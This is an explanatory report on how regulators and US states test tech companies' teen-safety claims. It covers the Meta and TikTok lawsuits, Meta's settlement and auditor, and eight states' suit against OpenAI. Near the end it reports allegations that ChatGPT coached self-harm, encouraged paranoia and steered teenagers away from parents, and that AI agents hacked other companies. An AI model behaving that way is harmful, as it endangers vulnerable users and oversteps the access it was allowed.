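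The Commission also has its own interests. Officials described the case about TikTok's feed as a "scene setter" for the KIDS Act, a law the Commission proposed in September 2026. They said the investigation directly inspired the proposed rule that would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement to recommend content to children. This is a reason to want the underlying numbers before treating a press release as proof, though it doesn't make the findings wrong, and the Commission has to be able to defend them in court.

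The European Commission will soon be able to ask for OpenAI's numbers too, because ChatGPT must meet the DSA's heavier duties by January 2027. Officials could then request data that OpenAI doesn't publish, such as its detectors' error rates, and look at whether advertising gives OpenAI a reason to keep people talking. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that OpenAI announced ads in ChatGPT across Europe a few weeks before the designation, and that it must now cover its advertising system in its risk assessment. OpenAI could object that questions about ordinary chat fall outside a search engine's duties.

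If the Commission opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the speed of the Meta investigation, preliminary findings would arrive in about March 2029. By then, OpenAI would have replaced its current models many times. The Commission could help outsiders sooner by publishing a few aggregate figures with its findings, such as how much time teenagers spend on Instagram after dismissing the reminder. An average across millions of accounts wouldn't identify anyone, and a company would struggle to claim it as a trade secret.

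## Court documents, whistleblowers and settlements

The European Commission summarises its evidence in a press release and rarely publishes the documents. A US state that sues a company over its safety statements eventually has to present its evidence to a judge or jury, and some of it becomes public in the process.

### How a wellbeing claim becomes a lawsuit

Every US state has a consumer-protection law against deceptive business practices, and its attorney general can sue to enforce it. The laws vary, but the state must generally show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead ordinary people on a matter they care about. It usually doesn't have to prove that the statement harmed anyone. Suppose a company tells parents that its time limit helps teenagers cut down, although its own experiment found almost no effect. A state could argue that the company deceived parents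 even if no teenager was worse off.

The law encourages companies to be accurate, but also to be vague, because vague statements are legally safer. Courts tend to treat a line like "we care deeply about teens" as puffery, sales talk that no sensible person relies on. But a promise that adults can't message teenagers who don't follow them is specific enough for a state to prove false.

The possible penalty grows with the number of violations. Louisville Public Media reported that Kentucky, in its suit against TikTok, asked for up to $2,000 per violation, the company's profits from the conduct, and a court order against the conduct.

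In a lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents and question the other's witnesses under oath, a process called discovery. A state suing a company can obtain emails in which employees discussed what a feature was for, and then make those employees explain what they meant.

News coverage often mixes several kinds of court material that deserve different weight:

| Material | What it establishes | Example |
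|---|---|---|
| Complaint | What the state says it can prove | Eight states' claim that OpenAI misled people about safety testing |
| Internal document | That someone at the company wrote it | A 2023 Meta slide about accepting fines |
| Testimony | What a witness will say under oath | A former Meta director's account of internal surveys |
| Ruling before trial | That the two sides' evidence conflicts enough to need a trial | A June 2026 ruling on the states' claims against Meta |
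| Verdict | That a jury found the claim more likely true than not | New Mexico's case against Meta |
| Settlement | What the company agreed to pay and do | Meta's August 2026 agreement with most US states |

### Redacted documents

Companies usually hand over documents on condition that the state keeps them confidential. If the state quotes them in a complaint, it blacks out those passages in the public version, and a judge may later decide which passages should stay secret. A judge can also seal a whole filing so the public can't read it.

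Kentucky blacked out large parts of its 119-page complaint against TikTok in 2024, but reporters could still read the text underneath, including the result of TikTok's experiment on its 60-minute limit. Allyn and colleagues reported that a judge then sealed the entire complaint at the attorney general's request, but the figures were already public.

Parents would have found that result more useful than anything in TikTok's announcement. The redacted passages in other complaints may not all be so damaging, but they aren't necessarily trade secrets either.

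Most of the exposed text was the state's own selection and summary of TikTok's documents. According to one passage, TikTok changed its algorithm after finding that it prioritized videos of "not attractive subjects". Louisville Public Media could report only that the wording seemed to suggest TikTok had deliberately excluded such people. The full document might confirm this or show that the engineers were fixing a different problem.

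Nebraska published passages of its complaint against TikTok that it had previously redacted. According to the Nebraska Attorney General's *Released Excerpts from Internal TikTok Documents*, TikTok knew that safety features such as age verification and Family Pairing were easy to get round or not widely used, yet considered them "good talking point[s]" with policymakers. If that is right, TikTok was promoting features that it had reason to doubt. But the attorney general's office built that sentence from quotations only a few words long, so readers can't tell whether the employee who called a feature a good talking point also knew how few people used it.

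### What insiders revealed

Whistleblowers can disclose documents that a state wouldn't have known to ask for. In 2021, the Wall Street Journal used documents from Frances Haugen, a former Meta product manager, to report that the company knew Instagram could harm teenagers' mental health and body image. A group of attorneys general then investigated, and 29 states sued in 2023 (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). The trial began in August 2026, five years after the first reports.

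One of the witnesses was Arturo Béjar, a former Meta engineering director who later tested Instagram's safety tools for the audit that Fairplay published. He testified that Meta's internal studies found much higher rates of harmful experiences among young users than the company acknowledged in public (Ruwitch, 2026, *California says states, Meta agree to $17 billion settlement*).

Two very different rates can both be correct if one counts views and the other counts people. Meta's public reports have usually given the prevalence of harmful content as a share of all views. Suppose that one view in 2,000 (0.05%) is of harmful content, and that a teenager sees 2,000 posts a week. If harmful posts are spread at random, the chance of seeing at least one that week is:

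1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

In practice, recommendations would concentrate such posts among fewer teenagers, who would see more of them. Even so, a company could truthfully publish the 0.05% figure while its own survey showed that a large share of teenagers had seen something harmful. A court would have to decide whether publishing only the lower figure misled people, which would depend on what the company implied it meant.

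Béjar also testified that Meta consistently put profit ahead of safety. This claim is weaker evidence than his account of the surveys, because other people can check the surveys, while his judgement of Meta's priorities depends on which parts of the company he saw. He also left Meta before it launched Teen Accounts in 2024, so he can't say from experience how employees assessed them.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

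New Mexico's lawsuit against Meta went to a verdict. The state sued in December 2023, alleging that Meta's design choices and deceptive statements had exposed children to harms that included sexual exploitation (New Mexico Legislature, *State of New Mexico v. Meta*, 2026). A jury considered the deception claims between 2 February and 24 March 2026, and a judge heard the public nuisance claim in May (New Mexico First Judicial District Court, *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree*, 2026).

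The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the risks its platforms pose to children, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. It also found that Meta had knowingly broken New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act. The jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed $375 million in penalties, according to *Meta's $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026). That is $5,000 per violation, the most the law normally allows for a willful violation.

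The state's lawyer had asked for at least $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children*. At $5,000 per violation, that would have required 400,000 violations. The jury seems to have agreed with the state about how serious the violations were but counted fewer of them. The $375 million total is a poor guide to how false Meta's statements were, since courts can count one misleading statement many times if many people saw it.

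This verdict is much better evidence than a complaint, because Meta had seven weeks to answer the state's case. But the verdict concerned what Meta told people about risk, so it doesn't show whether a particular feature, such as Instagram's time reminder, works.

On 6 August, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Meta had created a public nuisance, which is something that harms the community as a whole, as air pollution does. A company can create one without saying anything false. Hendrix (2026) reports in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund* that the judge found Meta's platforms had contributed to a youth mental health crisis and facilitated child sexual exploitation. Meta must pay $567 million into a fund to address the harm, which brings New Mexico's total to $942 million.

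Biedscheid also ordered warnings on the platforms, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month for users under 18, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. That averages three hours a day, though a teenager could use most of it at weekends. The order sets no deadline for these changes and covers only New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal both the verdict and the judge's ruling.

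### The states' trial in Oakland

The larger case, in federal court in Oakland, California, ended without a verdict. California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey accused Meta of misleading the public about the risks to teenagers. Those four and other states also accused it of collecting data on children under 13 without parental consent.

JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* reports that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected Meta's attempt to end the case before trial in June 2026, because the two sides disputed facts about the alleged deception that only a trial could settle. Her ruling wasn't a finding that Meta had deceived anyone. Even a jury verdict might not have settled the matter, because the judge planned to use an eight-member advisory jury to help her decide, as *Meta To Head To Aug. Advisory Trial In States' Addiction MDL* (Atkins, 2026) reported.

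The trial opened on 18 August, and the jury heard from two Meta whistleblowers, a psychologist and two current managers. On 25 August the states showed one of the managers, Instagram design director Francesco Fogu, a slide deck he had co-written in 2023. According to Daily Journal's *Meta's $16.7B deal puts new limits on teens' Facebook, Instagram use* (2026), one slide read, "Sometimes we don't comply and accept a fine." Fogu said he didn't remember writing it.

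The slide is more candid than any press release would be, and it matters to anyone relying on fines to keep companies honest. It is less useful for judging wellbeing claims, because the deck was about how Meta responds to regulation and the sentence doesn't mention a law that Meta broke or a safety feature that failed. It may have described past behaviour, or just one of several options. The states chose it from a very large set of documents, and Meta's lawyers would presumably have chosen others.

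Later that day, the states questioned Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, about Take a Break, a feature that reminds people to close the app. They accused him of publicly promoting its use when very few teenagers had turned it on. A lawyer's accusation isn't evidence, but this one is consistent with Mosseri's own statement. When Instagram launched the feature in December 2021, he announced that more than 90% of teenagers who set the reminders in early tests kept them on. That figure covers only teenagers who had set reminders, so it could be true even if just 2% of all teenagers had set one.

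Mosseri was due to continue testifying the next morning, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was expected to testify later. Instead, Meta and the states settled. The public heard the accusation about Take a Break but not Mosseri's full answer, and documents the states had not yet shown in court may stay confidential.

Some documents may still come out in other cases. Hundreds of school districts and individuals are suing Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube before the same judge, and the next test trial is due in February 2027. But all four companies settled with the first school district before its trial. In a similar case in Los Angeles, Snap and TikTok settled before trial, while Meta and YouTube lost a $6 million verdict. Companies have a reason to settle when their documents are especially damaging, so evidence shown at trial may be less damaging than evidence in the cases that settle.

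### What Meta agreed to

The states and Meta asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to turn their settlement into a consent judgment, which the court can enforce (Oregon Department of Justice, *Joint Motion for Entry*, 2026). She said she received the motion at 6 am on 26 August. She questioned both sides that morning and entered the judgment later that day. The judgment covers 27 attorneys general (MLex, *Meta settlement with US states over addictive algorithms gets judge's approval*, 2026). The other states need their own judgments before Meta has to pay them (PPC Land, *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day*).

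JURIST puts Meta's main agreement, with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, at up to $17.1 billion. A separate agreement with Texas brings the total to about $18 billion. Meta will pay over ten years, but will owe about $5.3 billion of the total only if TikTok and YouTube adopt similar protections and pay the same amount between them. The judge doubted this would happen, since neither company is a party to the case.

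*What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The size of the payment doesn't prove that it did anything wrong. Meta had said in a court filing that penalties could reach $1.4 trillion. Legal experts thought that very unlikely, but even a 1.2% chance of losing $1.4 trillion is an expected loss of about $17 billion. A company that thought it would probably win could still sensibly pay that much to avoid the risk.

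The main protections become stricter halfway through the agreement:

| Requirement | First five years | Next five years |
|---|---|---|
| Default daily limit for ages 13 to 17, across Instagram and Facebook | Two hours | One hour |
| Default night-time block | Midnight to 6 am | 10 pm to 7 am |
| Independent auditor | Yes | Apparently not |

Meta must also turn off notifications during school hours, hide like counts, offer a feed that isn't personalised and improve its age checks. An outside firm will test the age checks every year.

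Only a parent can lift the time limit, whereas teenagers could dismiss Instagram's earlier reminder themselves. Outsiders can easily test this claim about how the limit works. A researcher could use Instagram for 70 minutes and Facebook for 50 with the same teenager's accounts, see whether both apps lock, and then try again with a second account. Gonzalez Rogers was also worried about workarounds and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't supervise them.

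Whether the limit helps teenagers is harder to determine. Meta argues in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) that teenagers who reach a limit on one app "simply move to another". Meta has a commercial reason to want the same limits on its rivals, but if it is right, teenagers could spend an hour less on Instagram under the new rules without getting an extra hour of sleep. Checking this would require data from the whole phone.

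The settlement might also allow a useful comparison, because Florida and New Mexico didn't join it, according to Searchlight New Mexico's *Meta settles with 52 AGs for $17B*. If Meta introduced the two-hour limit everywhere except Florida, researchers could compare how teenagers' sleep and total phone use changed in Florida and neighbouring Georgia. But Meta may find it simpler to apply the limit nationwide, and Florida might complicate the comparison by passing its own laws in the meantime.

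### The auditor and the ban on misleading statements

Meta must bring in an independent auditor with access to its relevant data, systems, records and staff, though JURIST notes that this covers only "nonprivileged" material. Legal privilege generally protects confidential communications with lawyers but not the underlying facts. The auditor should therefore be able to see how many teenagers reach the limit, but perhaps not a lawyer's memo interpreting the numbers.

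The auditor reports to a bipartisan committee of attorneys general, which has six members according to *Independent auditor overseeing US Meta compliance seen as linchpin to deal* (Swift, 2026). The public will get summaries of the findings. If the auditor finds a violation, the states can go back to court to enforce the agreement. Parents and researchers can't enforce it themselves, but they can send their own test results to an attorney general.

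According to Ortutay and Chan, the auditor will assess how effective the safety features are and how Meta implements them. That could make these audits more useful than those under the Digital Services Act, where a company can pass by meeting a weak benchmark it set itself. But "effective" could mean that a limit locks the app, that teenagers spend less time online or that they sleep better. If a summary used the word without defining it, readers would learn little more than they could from Meta's own announcement. The most useful figures would be the share of teenagers who reach the limit, the share whose parents lift it, and how much the teenagers who reach it used the apps before.

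Gioino reports that the auditor will check compliance for five years, while JURIST reports that most obligations last for ten. If the auditor starts when the limits do, the audits will end just as the one-hour limit begins. That would be a poor time to stop, because under a stricter limit teenagers have more reason to look for a way around it, and Meta has more to lose if they can't get around it.

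The agreement also prohibits "false, misleading, or deceptive statements" about Meta's safety features. State laws already ban deception, but a state can enforce a court order more quickly because it doesn't have to start a new lawsuit. The order therefore makes it riskier for Meta to announce things about Teen Accounts that its internal data contradict. The auditor has access to those data and could notice the discrepancy.

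New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, told Gioino that the settlement was "real progress" but weaker than what his state had won. He had hoped it would ban romantic and sexualised chatbot conversations with minors and do more to stop adults from targeting children in private messages. Because the settlement omits the chatbot ban, Meta's promises about how its AI treats teenagers could change with company policy.

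Torrez has a stake in the comparison, which doesn't entirely favour New Mexico. KANW's *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reported that the state asked for an independent monitor, but Swift notes that it didn't get an equivalent of the national auditor. The other states lack New Mexico's court findings about Meta's past conduct but have a better way to check what the company does next.

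Fairplay welcomed the night-time block but criticised the settlement for relying on parental tools and on nudges to take breaks. The criticism is fair for the nudges, given how little TikTok's prompt achieved. It applies less to the daily limit, which takes effect unless a parent intervenes.

### Eight states sue OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own courts under their consumer-protection laws. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) describes allegations that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged paranoia and coached people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from sharing personal information with their parents.

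In their main deception claim, the states allege that OpenAI misled people into thinking ChatGPT undergoes adequate safety testing while the company undermined safety to make money, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). The examples they cite include harmful conversations and cases in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked into other companies.

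To prove that OpenAI lied about testing, the states need more than examples of harmful replies from ChatGPT. They need to identify what OpenAI told the public, then show which tests it ran and what it learned from them. OpenAI's public record could help either side. The company admitted that it hadn't tested a 2025 version of ChatGPT for sycophancy before releasing it, but it has since published many test results, including some that got worse, which makes it harder to argue that it hid its failures. If the states used those disclosures against OpenAI, other companies might conclude that it is safer to publish less.

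OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It pointed to its safeguards for teenagers, its break reminders and its work with outside experts. It also said that nearly nine in ten teenage users use ChatGPT for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it.

None of this answers the claim about testing. The usage figures are also compatible with serious harm to a minority of teenagers. If 95% of teenagers spent five minutes a day on ChatGPT and 5% spent three hours, the average would be just under 14 minutes. A teenager who uses ChatGPT for homework may also confide in it at night. OpenAI could make its reply more informative by publishing how much time the heaviest-using 5% of teenagers spend and what they use it for.

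The evidence in the suits may also be out of date. Fortune notes that all of the incidents may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced ChatGPT for Teens. This matters less to a court, which has to decide whether OpenAI's statements were true when it made them, than to a parent who wants to know whether the product is safe now. The states argue that it is far from clear that the current version is less dangerous. Common Sense Media provided better evidence about that version than the older incidents do. A week before Fortune's report, it found that some of the new protections didn't work as intended, and it urged OpenAI to restrict ChatGPT to adults until the company could offer teenagers a safe product.

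Discovery could eventually produce the standards and error rates that OpenAI has not published, along with any experiment it has run on break reminders. But if OpenAI settles early, the public may never see them. The states could prevent this by making publication a condition of any settlement, as their 1998 settlement did when it required the tobacco companies to put millions of pages of internal documents online.
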